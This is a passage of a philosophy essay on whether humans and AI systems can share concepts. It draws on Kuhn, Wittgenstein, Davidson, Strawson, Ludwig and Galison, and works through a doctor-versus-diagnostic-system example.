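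The third premise is weaker. Rane and colleagues use the difference between Aristotle's physics and Newton's as a model of how far an AI system's concepts might be from ours. But their example of a wolf classifier doesn't support the comparison, because "has snow in it" describes the classifier's category well. To support the premise, researchers would have to find a group of categories that a system uses together to make predictions, that compete with the kinds humans use, and that no English paraphrase captures. Kuhn's examples show that the categories of two groups of chemists can differ in this way, but researchers would have to study the internals of AI systems to learn whether those of people and machines do too.

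### How much Kuhn's argument rules out

Kuhn's original claim of incommensurability sounded much stronger than his later version. According to Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, the 1962 claim covered scientists' standards and observations as well as the meanings of their words, and Kuhn described supporters of rival theories as working in "different worlds". Kuhn later said he had only ever meant that there was "some difference in some meanings of some words". Sankey thinks Kuhn changed his position, while McDowell thinks Kuhn's claim was always local.

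The local version rules out full sharing but allows a great deal of partial sharing. Both sides can use the words that keep their meanings to discuss the ones that don't. Kuhn thought "gold", for instance, was easy to translate because nearly every language has a word for it with much the same place in its vocabulary. This version plausibly implies that Priestley and Lavoisier failed to share part of their chemistry, but two chemists with the same training today need not have that problem. The argument therefore doesn't lead to implausible conclusions about people. If its third premise is true, what people and machines could share would be limited in a similar way.

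### Learning without translating

Davidson argued that we would have no reason to call something a language if we couldn't translate it. Kuhn replied that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian who explains phlogiston in English is teaching her readers the old vocabulary, and she can do this even if their own vocabulary has no equivalent for some of the old terms.

Kuhn argued that a historian who adds "phlogiston" to her English has to keep the added terms separate from the rest of her vocabulary. This was his answer to the possible objection that adding the terms makes translation possible. He compared them with "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Philosophers understand the word, but nobody uses it to predict the colour of the next emerald. Similarly, a historian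 can use the terms of phlogiston chemistry to explain an experiment but won't use them to plan one, and her readers have to know at every point which chemistry she is using. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn also held that a statement from a new theory can be nonsense, rather than false, in the older vocabulary.

This seems a good defence of the difference between learning and translating, but it is less clear that we should require exact translation. Kindi (2019), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, observes that before Kuhn and Feyerabend, people thought literature was hard to translate but scientific texts were not. Kuhn thought the two were alike. A translator of either has to choose between versions that each lose something, and may reasonably choose differently in different places. But we don't conclude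 from the difficulty of translating poetry that speakers of different languages have nothing in common.

If Kuhn is right, people might learn to use a machine's categories from examples, as students learn "force" and "mass", even if English can't express those categories exactly. It would be harder to tell whether the machine had learnt human categories, because speakers can learn the same words in different ways without anyone noticing.

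Kuhn illustrates this with two ways of learning "mass". One student learns the word through Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discovers the law of gravity by observation. Another learns the word through the law of gravity and discovers the second law by observation. The students apply "mass" to the same things and accept the same laws, so the difference doesn't normally matter. But if the moon turned out not to move as Newton's theory predicts, the first student could consider revising the law of gravity but not the second law, because the second law is part of what she means by "mass". The reverse would be true for the other student.

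People and language models learn words in ways that differ much more than this. They may agree in every familiar case and still disagree about a new one. This shows only that shared concepts aren't guaranteed, and since the students are human, the same uncertainty exists between people. It is still a reason to test a model on unusual cases before assuming that it shares a concept with us.

### The argument from body and form of life

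In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He used the phrase "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions that give words their use. People can make promises, for example, because they rely on one another, remember what others have said and resent being let down. If a lion said "I promise" but did none of these things, it would be hard to say what the lion meant.

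This suggests a third argument:

1. Speakers can share the meaning of a word only if they share the activities, needs and reactions in which it has its use.
2. AI systems have no human body and do not share these activities, needs and reactions.
3. So AI systems cannot share the meanings of human words, or the ontology that people express with them.

In *Ontology and AI Paradigms*, Krzanowski and Polak (2022) reach a similar conclusion without relying on Wittgenstein. They call the difference between AI and human ontologies an "ontological gap". Their explanation comes from biosemiotics, the study of how living things find meaning in their surroundings. An animal's body and actions determine which parts of the world matter to it, and it builds its ontology from those parts. People can also tell their picture of the world from the world itself, and they take responsibility for the difference.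 Krzanowski and Polak think that AI systems do neither, and that even robots that move and act have nothing at stake.

Krzanowski and Polak argue that a self-driving car and a human driver have different ontologies. The car treats a pedestrian as an obstacle to avoid, and hitting one violates a programmed constraint. A human driver who hits a pedestrian violates moral and legal rules and may face punishment.

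The example doesn't quite establish this. A driver who didn't care about other people would still know that there was a person in the road. She would lack the right concern for the person, but she could have the same list of what exists as anyone else. Krzanowski and Polak could reply that a person is by definition someone who can be wronged, so a system without any idea of wronging lacks the kind "person". But then the system would need to understand what counts as wronging someone, and it isn't obvious that this requires a human body or a fear of punishment.

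Krzanowski and Polak are also unsure whether the gap is permanent. They call the differences that come from having different bodies "impassable", but end by treating the gap as a technical failure that engineers can resolve in time. Both claims could be true if engineers can greatly narrow the gap without closing it, in which case the argument would rule out a fully shared ontology but not a partly shared one.

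The argument's first premise is its weakest because it leaves open how much of a life speakers have to share. If they had to share all of it, people who have never been pregnant couldn't talk about pregnancy with those who have, but they can. In 2019, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that adults blind from birth judged the similarity of verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle" much as sighted adults did. The blind adults could hardly have learnt this by looking, but they share the rest of human life with sighted people, so the result doesn't show that language alone would be enough.

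Wittgenstein's own remark may also not be about translation. Just before it, he describes a visitor to a country with strange traditions who has mastered the language but still can't understand the people. If the lion is a similar case, we might be able to translate what it said and still be unable to make sense of it. The remark would then concern a failure of understanding that also happens between people.

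### Whether text supplies part of a shared life

A lion is physically much more like us than a language model is. It gets hungry, feels pain and looks after its young, but it has no language. Although a language model has no such life, it learns from an enormous record of human life, including how people apologise, what they count as breaking a promise, what frightens them and when they forgive each other. To predict that record, the model has to learn many of the patterns in how people use words like "promise" and "forgive", which gives it part of what Wittgenstein's lion lacks.

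Text doesn't give a model everything. Someone can read every book about thirst without becoming thirsty, and a model can describe the obligation to keep a promise without being answerable for breaking one. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models' associations with abstract nouns contained little about feelings, which is consistent with this, although the same models did much better when asked to rate words for emotion directly.

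Rane and colleagues suggest that other kinds of training could supply some of what is missing. They draw on Susan Carey's theory that children first learn some words as placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning. They see a partial parallel in Imagen, a system that generates images from text. Imagen starts with a component that already represents words and learns to connect those representations with pictures, so that "apple" is linked to how apples look. They consider this only a first step, because people also adjust their concepts to one another in conversation. A machine that could do this would be taking part in a human activity, not only learning from records of it.

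Some words require more of a shared life than others. Someone can learn "checkmate" from the rules of chess and records of games, and a machine that plays chess already takes part in the activity where the word is used. "Thirst" is harder, because people use it partly to express a bodily need that a language model doesn't have, though a model can still learn that thirst exists, who suffers from it and what relieves it. The argument gives a reason to doubt that humans and AI systems can fully share the meaning of words like "thirst", but for words like "checkmate" it shows at most that sharing isn't guaranteed.

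## Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

Priestley's chemistry and Wittgenstein's lion suggest that other speakers could have concepts we can't express. Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, thought that this idea stops making sense when taken to its extreme. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he criticises conceptual relativism, the view that people organise experience through different systems of categories, called conceptual schemes, and that what is real in one scheme may not be real in another.

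Davidson noticed that relativists describe these alien schemes in ordinary English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too alien to be matched with English, and then used English to report what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn described old science in modern words. Relativists often speak of different points of view, but we can make sense of two views of a mountain only if we can place both on one map, and then we can compare them.

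We can set out Davidson's argument as follows:

1. People have different conceptual schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other.
2. A completely untranslatable language would be one whose sentences were largely true but had no translation into ours.
3. We have no understanding of truth in a language that is independent of translation.
4. So we can't make sense of a completely untranslatable language.
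5. Where we can translate part of a language, we do it by taking its speakers to be right about most things. Nothing then forces us to say that they have different concepts from ours rather than different beliefs.
6. So partial failures of translation don't give us a clear idea of different schemes either.

### From schemes to languages

Speakers of French and English can share a conceptual scheme, so Davidson identifies a scheme with a set of languages that can all be translated into one another. He rejects the alternative that the mind has categories separate from those of its language. He argues that nobody can set aside their language and go on thinking, so nobody could compare schemes from outside.

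Vocabulary alone doesn't show which conceptual scheme someone has. Davidson imagines being a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about bodily states instead of feelings. A citizen who obeys may use the new phrases exactly as he used the old ones. The minister has to interpret him to find out whether anything but his vocabulary has changed.

### Total failure of translation

Davidson believed roughly that if we can't translate a noise, we have no evidence that it is speech, but he thought this claim needed an argument. He therefore asked what, other than being translatable, could make something a language with its own scheme. He found two answers in the writings of relativists: a scheme organises the world or our experience, or it fits them.

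Davidson argues that a language can organise the world only if the world already contains things to arrange, just as organising a wardrobe means arranging the things in it. We have to pick these things out in our own terms. A language that sorted the same things differently might have predicates that match none of ours, but we could say so only because both languages were about the same objects. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally in this way, but such failures don't help us imagine a language we can't translate at all.

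Davidson argues that saying a theory fits all possible experience is just saying that it is true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable. Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply a sentence of a certain form for each sentence in that language. For Spanish, one such sentence is "'La nieve es blanca' is true if and only if snow is white." The words after "if and only if" translate the Spanish sentence. Davidson thought that this requirement captures our best understanding of truth, so we can't use truth to identify a language that has no translation.

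This step is open to doubt. Tarski's requirement specifies what a theory of truth for a language has to imply, but we can apply the word "true" without such a theory. Someone who trusts a Hungarian physicist may believe her latest paper is true without understanding a word of it. A follower of Davidson can reply that this person assumes somebody could translate the paper. But that assumption may come from what we know about Hungarian rather than from what "true" means.

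Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, adds that schemes might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. He also points out that Davidson can do without this part of the argument. If we could never be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts, we could not judge that their language is wholly untranslatable either. So Davidson's case has to depend mainly on the argument about partial failure.

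### Radical interpretation and charity

Davidson's version of Quine's radical translation is called radical interpretation. The interpreter starts without knowing what a speaker's words mean or what the speaker believes. She can't work out either one first, because whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. Davidson lets her start with evidence about which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.

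Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using "yawl" for what we call a ketch than to have mistaken one boat for the other. We reinterpret his word to avoid attributing a strange mistake to him.

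The principle of charity applies this reasoning to a whole language. As far as possible, the interpreter matches each sentence with circumstances that she believes are present when the speaker holds it true. She can still decide that he is wrong when the error is easy to explain, for instance because it was dark. She needs charity to begin interpreting at all, because if she allowed him to be wrong about everything, any translation would fit what he said.

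Davidson later gave more weight to the shared causes of what speaker and interpreter say. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that, on this view, what normally causes a belief helps determine what the belief is about, so most of a person's beliefs can't be false. Agreement between speaker and interpreter therefore follows from how beliefs get their content and isn't just a convenient assumption.

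Charity would also favour reading the wolf classifier's label as "snow or a light background", because the classifier is then right nearly every time.

Suppose an interpreter has understood most of what Priestley says and comes to "Burning charcoal gives off phlogiston." She can decide that he has a false belief about what happens in a fire, or that he has a concept she lacks. Davidson argues that no principle or evidence can force her to choose one reading over the other, because any test of what Priestley means also depends on what he believes. So if she says that Priestley has a different conceptual scheme, she tells us no more than if she says that he has different opinions.

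### What Davidson leaves open

Davidson thought every language must have at least one acceptable interpretation, but it can have several, because charity doesn't always narrow the possibilities to one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing objective decides between those that remain. Davidson didn't think this left any fact undiscovered. He compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but the temperature is the same.

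Davidson also refused to conclude that all speakers share one scheme and ontology. He thought that if we can't make sense of schemes that differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same. Goldberg objects that we can talk about the set of all possible worlds although there is no other such set. We could likewise call the set of all intertranslatable languages a single scheme, and contrast it with noises that aren't language. This seems right. Davidson says that we can identify local failures of translation only because the two languages have a common ontology, so his argument depends on speakers sharing a good deal, even if he doesn't call it a "scheme".

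### Speakers who understand more than we can

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who can never develop beyond the mental level of nine-year-olds. They will never understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to understand. Nagel thought we might be in the same position relative to more intelligent beings. He accused Davidson of idealism, in the sense of making what exists depend on what our minds can grasp. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the view Nagel attacks as a "conceivability thesis": if something exists, someone with mental capacities roughly like ours could conceive that it exists.

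Davidson's paper is about what could count as a language, and it doesn't rule out things that no speaker of any language ever thinks about. He could add that the children in Nagel's example would understand most of what adults say about dogs, dinner and the weather. They would then have good reason to think that the adults were speaking, and would fail to understand only part of what they said, such as the talk about relativity. Davidson explicitly set aside cases in which translation works in only one direction.

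Nagel's example becomes harder to answer if the more intelligent beings say little that we can follow. Davidson discusses a related case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If what they told us about Plutonian made no sense, we might suspect that we had misunderstood Saturnian.

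This reply works if our only evidence is a Saturnian's testimony. But Nagel's children could also watch engineers exchange incomprehensible remarks for a year and then put a satellite into orbit. The children could reasonably conclude that the remarks meant something. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means. But if that interpreter may be cleverer than we are, his argument shows only that somebody, perhaps not us, could interpret every language.

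### Untranslatable but not unintelligible

Kuhn's distinction between learning a language and translating it leads to a different objection, that failing to translate a language doesn't show there is nothing in it to understand. Davidson's best reply is to count what a bilingual learns as part of what she can interpret, and to let English grow as she teaches others the new words. His conclusion would then be that we could translate or learn any possible language. This is more plausible than his original conclusion, but Kuhn could accept it without giving up anything he cared about.

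We can also recognise a language before we understand it. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but archaeologists are confident it is writing. Linear A isn't a clear counterexample to Davidson's argument, because a language that nobody has translated may still be translatable. Archaeologists recognise the numbers on many of the tablets and think the scribes were recording goods, so they have already begun to interpret the tablets in the way Davidson describes.

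### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, rejects the first premise, arguing that a natural language isn't a conceptual scheme because millions of people speak Chinese without sharing a view of the world. A set of sentences that people believe isn't a scheme either, because a scheme is the framework of categories that shapes their beliefs and can't itself be true or false.

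Wang also argues that people with different schemes may disagree about which sentences can be true or false, and not mainly about which ones are true. His example is a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western doctor won't call this false, because she doesn't know how anyone could establish it and can't tell whether it asserts anything. If the central claims of one scheme have no truth value from the standpoint of the other, an interpreter can't begin by assuming that she and the speaker agree about them.

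A follower of Davidson can answer that the two doctors agree about a great deal. Both recognise the patient, the pain and the spleen, and Wang explains in English the theory that illness comes from a loss of balance between two parts of the body, yin and yang. The Western doctor might well reply that yin does not exist, so the claim is false. Even if she says that it is neither true nor false, she has identified a local failure against a background she understands. Charity requires agreement in many ordinary cases, but not about the most theoretical claims.

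Wang accepts much of this background. He thinks that evolution has given all human cultures some basic concepts, including lasting objects, identity, space and time. In his view, these concepts make possible the common-sense experience that more advanced schemes organise. This also answers Davidson's complaint that schemes need raw material free of all concepts, because the material can already involve concepts as long as the competing schemes share them.

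Wang's position still requires a distinction between concepts and beliefs. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of a river, in which the bed stands for concepts and the water for beliefs. The water slowly changes the bed, and no sharp boundary separates them, but we can still tell them apart. This is a good answer to Davidson's fifth premise. Davidson shows that we can't draw an exact line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs, but many useful distinctions have unclear boundaries.

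Wang's answer is less helpful for AI, because AI systems didn't evolve with us. Whether they have anything like our concept of a lasting object depends on what they learned in training.

### Whether a language model has a world of its own

In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi (2024) argues that a language model combines many representations into a stable but imperfect whole, a "representational reality" internal to the computation. On her view, the model's words don't refer to things outside it. It connects the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare" through patterns in text, without childhood memories of the Mediterranean. The world it has built is not the one we live in. Fazi still regards its output as real language, because she thinks producing language always consists of combining representations into a unified structure.

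Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies that this separate world is a conceptual scheme of the kind Davidson rejected. Denson agrees that models produce real language, but infers that this language must be about our world. When a model makes up a court case, we can call it an error only because we take the sentence to be about real courts and understand most of what the model says around it.

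The words we read still differ greatly from the lists of numbers inside the model. Denson argues that this difference isn't a failure of translation, because the numbers aren't a language. We don't expect to translate the electrical activity of a brain into English either, although a person couldn't speak without it.

Denson also has to explain how charity can apply if the model believes nothing. He suggests that the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text broadly shape the model's output. Training breaks the link between any one sentence and what its author believed, but the output as a whole remains connected to the things those people wrote about.

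In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) answers that the error exists only for us. A model that invents a court case is producing a probable continuation, as it always does. People and models have "only shared tokens" (the units of text they exchange) and no shared ontology. She compares our exchanges with models to a meeting with aliens, and describes three worlds: ours, the machine's, and a common one that the two sides have to construct. She denies that this makes her a relativist, since she thinks we can, with effort, compare the worlds. She also objects to Davidson's treatment of interpretation as a kind of translation.

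Fazi is right about the made-up court case. Calling it an error shows how we read the sentence, and someone could find errors in randomly generated text in the same way. But her claim that only tokens are shared is hard to reconcile with her claim that the output is real language. If the model's "sea" doesn't refer to the sea, we need some other reason to think it means anything. Coherence among the model's representations isn't obviously enough, since the moves in a chess program are also coherent but aren't statements.

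Davidson's later emphasis on causes helps Denson up to a point. The sea affects a text-only model only through what people have written about it, but most of us know about Napoleon in the same way, and we still refer to him. Many current systems also take in images or run the programs they write, so their surroundings can affect them more directly. At most, this gives us a reason to think that a model's words are about the same world as ours, but it doesn't show that the model's categories match ours.

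### When the method may not apply

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that radical interpretation might fail with an AI system. We might recognise that a system is intelligently sorting things into categories but find that none of our own categories sorts them the same way. We could then apply the method to the system but would get no translation.

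Davidson accepts that one language can have predicates that match none in another, provided that both languages refer to the same objects. If an AI system sorts hospital patients into two groups that we can't describe, we still know that it is sorting patients. Such a case counts against the view that we can always find a translation, but not against Davidson's claim that we can't make sense of a complete failure of translation.

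Cappelen and Dever's other reason, which they consider more important, is that the system may lack the states that the method needs. Depending on the version of the method, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires, rational action, or knowledge to a speaker. They think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs. But they don't conclude that these systems' outputs are meaningless. People build the systems for their own purposes, so something like radical interpretation might still work if it took those purposes into account.

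A strict follower of Davidson would say that a system without beliefs produces no speech to interpret, and so has no untranslatable language either. This protects Davidson's argument, but it also means we can't use it to determine whether the system's internal categories match ours. Denson avoids this conclusion by interpreting the model's output without attributing beliefs to the model. But he then relies on the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text, and we should expect a system trained to predict their words to agree with them, whatever categories it uses.

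Whether a model has states enough like beliefs may depend on how it behaves. If it reverses its answer whenever a user objects, an interpreter can't tell which sentence it holds true, so she can't begin to interpret it. If it says that a program contains a fault, maintains this when challenged, repairs the fault and revises the claim only when a test fails, she could attribute to it a belief about the program, at least in the thin sense that Davidson's method requires.

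## How much sharing is enough

Davidson's argument requires speakers to share a good deal, but it doesn't establish how much, or what they can do with what they share. Other philosophers have started from conversations that succeed even though the speakers' categories differ. P. F. Strawson thought that all people share a core of basic categories. Others have variously argued that speakers need only have similar thoughts, need to recognise some of the same kinds of thing, or need only agree on what to do with a few common terms. We can compare these views by applying each to the same imaginary case.

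### A doctor and a diagnostic system

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system both classify 1,000 patients with breathing trouble as having either asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Asthma often starts in childhood and varies from day to day, while COPD usually follows years of smoking and gets steadily worse. The doctor and the system agree on 950 patients, 600 with asthma and 350 with COPD. The other 50 have features of both diseases. Based on their history, the doctor diagnoses 30 with asthma and 20 with COPD. The system uses a blood-test pattern that predicts who will improve on inhaled steroids, and it gives each of the 50 the opposite label.

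The totals barely show the disagreement, because the doctor counts 630 patients with asthma and the system counts 620. If the hospital checks the system on 20 patients chosen at random, there is a better than one in three chance that the sample includes none of the 50 patients they disagree on and the system gets a perfect score. At a specialist clinic where half the patients are borderline, the two would agree only half the time. A high rate of agreement therefore means little unless we know which patients it was measured on.

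### Strawson's common core

In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson set out to describe the concepts that people cannot do without. The Philosophers' Magazine's *rediscovering the past* quotes his claim that human thinking has a "massive central core" with no history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* lists the core concepts as body, person, space, time, causation, meaning, reference and truth. Strawson thought that we don't have to justify using these concepts by defining them in terms of sense experience or science, because no level of thought is more basic or secure.

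Strawson's argument in *Individuals* begins with conversation. When a speaker mentions a particular thing, the hearer must be able to tell which one she means. A description isn't always enough, since something elsewhere in the universe might fit it equally well. Speakers solve this problem by relating everything they talk about to themselves within a single system of places and times. Strawson thought that material bodies hold this system together, because they take up space and last long enough for people to find them again. He regarded persons as equally basic, and argued that a person is a single thing that has both a weight and feelings, not a mind attached to a body. According to Philosophy Now, he meant this to be true of any concept of a person, not just ours.

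On this view, two speakers share enough if they can pick out the same people and things and recognise them again. A doctor and a system that share this much can both refer to the woman who came in with a cough in March and returned in October, so they can establish that they have labelled her differently. But what they share doesn't include the concept of asthma, so it won't help them settle which label is right.

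Even a system with good labels might lack this core. If it treats each visit as a separate case, it has no equivalent of one patient who came twice. Engineers could test for this by replacing her March record with another patient's and checking whether the system's October assessment changes. If it never does, the system isn't connecting the two visits.

Strawson's core concepts may also be only human. McGinn, in *Types of Metaphysics*, notes that psychologists find concepts such as body, person and cause in people everywhere, but that what people believe has no logical bearing on what is true. The fact that people share these concepts also doesn't show how a machine must think. Strawson's best answer is his argument about conversation, which should apply to anything that refers to particular things. He tested its limits by imagining a being that experiences only sounds. Without space, this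 being couldn't distinguish hearing the same sound again from hearing a new one just like it. So Strawson added a continuous background note that rises and falls, and let each pitch serve as a "place" where a sound could continue unheard.

This example suggests that a speaker needs some way to pick out particular things, but not necessarily space. In a hospital's software, patient numbers and dates might partly serve this purpose. This version of the argument is more plausible, but its conclusion is weaker, because a machine could then refer to particular patients within a framework that only partly resembles ours.

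### Similar thoughts

Frege observed in 1892 that people can attach different senses to the same name. One person may think of Aristotle as the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great, and another as the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. Only the first person would learn something new from the sentence "Aristotle was born in Stagira." Frege thought we could tolerate such differences as long as both people referred to the same man, although he wanted to keep them out of an exact science.

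Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986, treats such differences as normal. On this theory, the hearer uses a speaker's words as evidence to infer what she wants to convey, and he doesn't need an exact copy of her thought. In one of their examples, Peter asks Mary if she wants to go to the cinema, and she replies that she is tired. Peter doesn't have to know exactly how tired she is, only that she is too tired for the cinema. His thought is similar enough to hers if he draws the conclusions she meant him to.

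When the system labels one of the clear cases "asthma", the doctor concludes that the patient's breathing will vary and that a steroid inhaler should help. Both conclusions are right, so the label has done its job. Now suppose the system gives the same label to one of the 20 patients whom the doctor would diagnose with COPD. She will still be right to expect steroids to help, but she may wrongly infer that the illness began in childhood. The two meanings of "asthma" are similar enough for choosing a treatment but not for reconstructing the patient's past. (The system may not intend anyone to conclude anything, but the people who built it presumably do.)

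This view needs a measure of similarity, and different measures can give different answers. If we count patients, the two categories agree 95 per cent of the time. If we compare what decides the borderline cases, they have little in common, because one category relies on the patient's history and the other on blood tests. Fodor and Lepore raised a deeper problem. To say that two people have mostly the same beliefs about asthma, we have to treat some of their beliefs as identical, but the point of appealing to similarity was to avoid explaining what makes beliefs identical.

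Relevance theory gives a partial answer. Two sides share enough for a particular conversation if the listener draws the conclusions the speaker intended. If both would prescribe the same inhaler, their understanding was similar enough for prescribing. But this doesn't give a single measure for all conversations. Researchers can measure how similar two systems' representations are, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

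### Overlapping kinds

Ludwig's *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge* examines how Indigenous communities and Western scientists classify plants, animals and soils, mostly using other researchers' fieldwork. The Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico call the jaguar *balam*, and zoologists call it *Panthera onca*. Both recognise the same animal because its bone structure, fur pattern and way of hunting occur together in what Ludwig calls a property cluster. A Maya hunter may know the smell of the jaguar's droppings and a zoologist may know its genetics. They can combine this knowledge because both know the same cluster.

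Scientists who counted Alaska's bowhead whales by eye estimated that there were fewer than 3,000. Indigenous whalers objected that the count missed whales that swam under the ice when the open channels closed. A new census that accounted for these whales gave an estimate of 6,000 to 8,000. The whalers could correct the scientists because both groups were talking about the same animals.

Ludwig gives two reasons why ontologies also diverge. One is that people have different goals. Maya farmers in Yucatán classify soils by depth, stoniness and drainage, which affect their crops but are often left out of Western soil classifications. The other is that some clusters of properties exist only locally. In the highlands of Chiapas, the mushrooms that the Tzeltal call *tsa' wakax* are small, brownish and inedible, and grow on grassland between June and October. In the Appalachian Mountains, mushrooms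 that fit the name might grow in other habitats and at other times of year, so Western mycologists have little reason to recognise the kind. They could learn it by taking an interest in the community's surroundings and purposes, but they couldn't simply add what the Tzeltal know to a kind they already had.

For Ludwig, two sides share enough to pool their knowledge of a kind if both recognise the same property cluster. The doctor and the system can therefore pool what they know about the 950 clear cases. The doctor knows how each patient's illness began, and the system has found patterns across thousands of blood tests, so together they may reach conclusions that neither could reach alone. For the 50 borderline patients, the system relies on a cluster that the doctor doesn't treat as a disease, though she could learn to use it alongside her own diagnosis. She should first check whether the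 cluster is local. If it depends on how one hospital orders its blood tests, it may be as unreliable elsewhere as *tsa' wakax* would be in the Appalachians.

Ludwig also warns that scientists who accept only the knowledge that fits their own categories will disregard everything else a community knows. He argues for ontological self-determination, the freedom of communities to use their own ontologies. In *Transformative Transdisciplinarity*, Ludwig and El-Hani (2025) extend the idea of partial overlap to values and ways of knowing, drawing on nine years of work with two fishing communities in north-eastern Brazil. Similarly, if a hospital's records allow only the system's labels, the doctor's way of grouping the 50 patients will disappear from them, even though nobody has shown that it was worse.

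### Coordinating without agreeing

In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Galison describes cooperation that requires even less agreement. Anthropologists know of groups that trade regularly although they disagree about what the goods mean, or even what trading is. Galison uses "trading zone" for a setting where such groups work out local rules of exchange. He applies the idea to physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own journals, meetings and standards of proof, and often disagree about which entities exist.

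His main example is the mass of the electron. In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field. Abraham believed the electron was a rigid sphere, and Lorentz believed it flattened as it moved. Albert Einstein started from how clocks and rulers measure time and space, and didn't try to explain mass by electromagnetism. Kuhn thought that the older concept of mass and Einstein's were so different that physicists could measure the two in the same way only at low speeds. But the experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer used electric and magnetic fields to measure the mass of very fast electrons, and the theorists all accepted that the results could help decide between their theories. When Kaufmann's results went against his theory, Lorentz wrote that he had to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann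 had done the experiment properly but accepted that it was relevant.

Galison compares these physicists' common language to a pidgin, a simplified language that groups develop for trade and that can grow into a full native language, called a creole. He insists that the physicists weren't translating one another's theories. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts developed a technical jargon like this. They represented complicated microwave components as simple "equivalent circuits" that gave the same output for each input but left out the details of the fields inside.

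A trading zone can be very small. Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, describes how mathematicians and string theorists arrived at the same counting problem in geometry by different routes. The mathematicians' answer was 2,682,549,425. The physicists, whose methods the mathematicians found incomprehensible, got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, corrected it, and got the physicists' number. At first the two groups shared hardly anything but this number, but that was enough to reveal a mistake. Joint papers and graduate programmes followed.

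For Galison, two groups share enough if they agree on a procedure within a limited area. The doctor and the system could use a flag, "R", that means "test this patient's breathing before and after a month of steroids". Neither would need the other's concept of asthma to use it. The test results would serve the same purpose as the electron measurements. If steroids helped the 20 borderline patients whom the system labels asthmatic but not the 30 whom the doctor labels asthmatic, she would have a reason to follow the system's grouping when prescribing steroids, whatever she thought asthma was.

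The flag wouldn't explain why the system chose a patient, and it would be useless for questions outside the procedure. Physicists can also do much more with a limited common language because they already share a human form of life and can ask each other what they mean. Some of what they rely on may be Strawson's core.

Critics have objected that the trade metaphor assumes equal partners. Galison replies that the radio engineers had much less prestige than the physicists and still influenced them. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to ignore everything that didn't affect a system's output, and later applied this approach to quantum electrodynamics. A diagnostic system could also influence a doctor, but the hospital and the manufacturer would probably set the terms of the exchange, and the doctor and the system might have little influence over them.

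### What different tasks require

A doctor and an AI system can exchange predictions without having any diagnostic categories in common. They only need the same definition of the outcome, such as hospital admission within a year. Predicting the system's behaviour is harder, because the doctor has to learn how it groups patients before she can tell which label it will give a borderline case.

Explanation requires more overlap. The doctor learns very little from "This patient improved because she belongs to group two" without knowing what the patients in that group have in common, so the doctor needs something like Ludwig's shared clusters. Agreement on labels isn't enough even for the 950 clear cases. The system might label a patient asthmatic because an earlier doctor had prescribed asthma medicine. The label would then be a good guide to what that earlier doctor thought, but it wouldn't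 explain the patient's symptoms.

Small differences between categories can be dangerous when the doctor gives the system instructions. Some long-acting inhalers that open the airways are a standard treatment for COPD but are unsafe for people with asthma unless they also take a steroid. Suppose the doctor instructs the system never to recommend one of these inhalers without a steroid for a patient with asthma. The system applies the rule to the 620 patients it labels asthmatic, which leaves out 30 whom the doctor meant to protect. She could solve this without sharing the system's category by extending the rule to anyone either of them labels asthmatic. The rule would then cover 650 patients, including 20 who don't need it by her diagnosis. Partial overlap is enough for this instruction, but only if she knows that the categories differ.

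Moral agreement depends on different concepts. To put the neediest patients first, the doctor and the system have to use the same concept of need. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a system used in American health care to select patients for extra help. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

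A better measure of need would have prevented this failure, but people who agree about who is ill can still disagree about whom to treat first. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that humans disagree, often violently, about values even though they share many concepts. They therefore claim only that shared concepts are a precondition for shared values.

### Two proposals for AI

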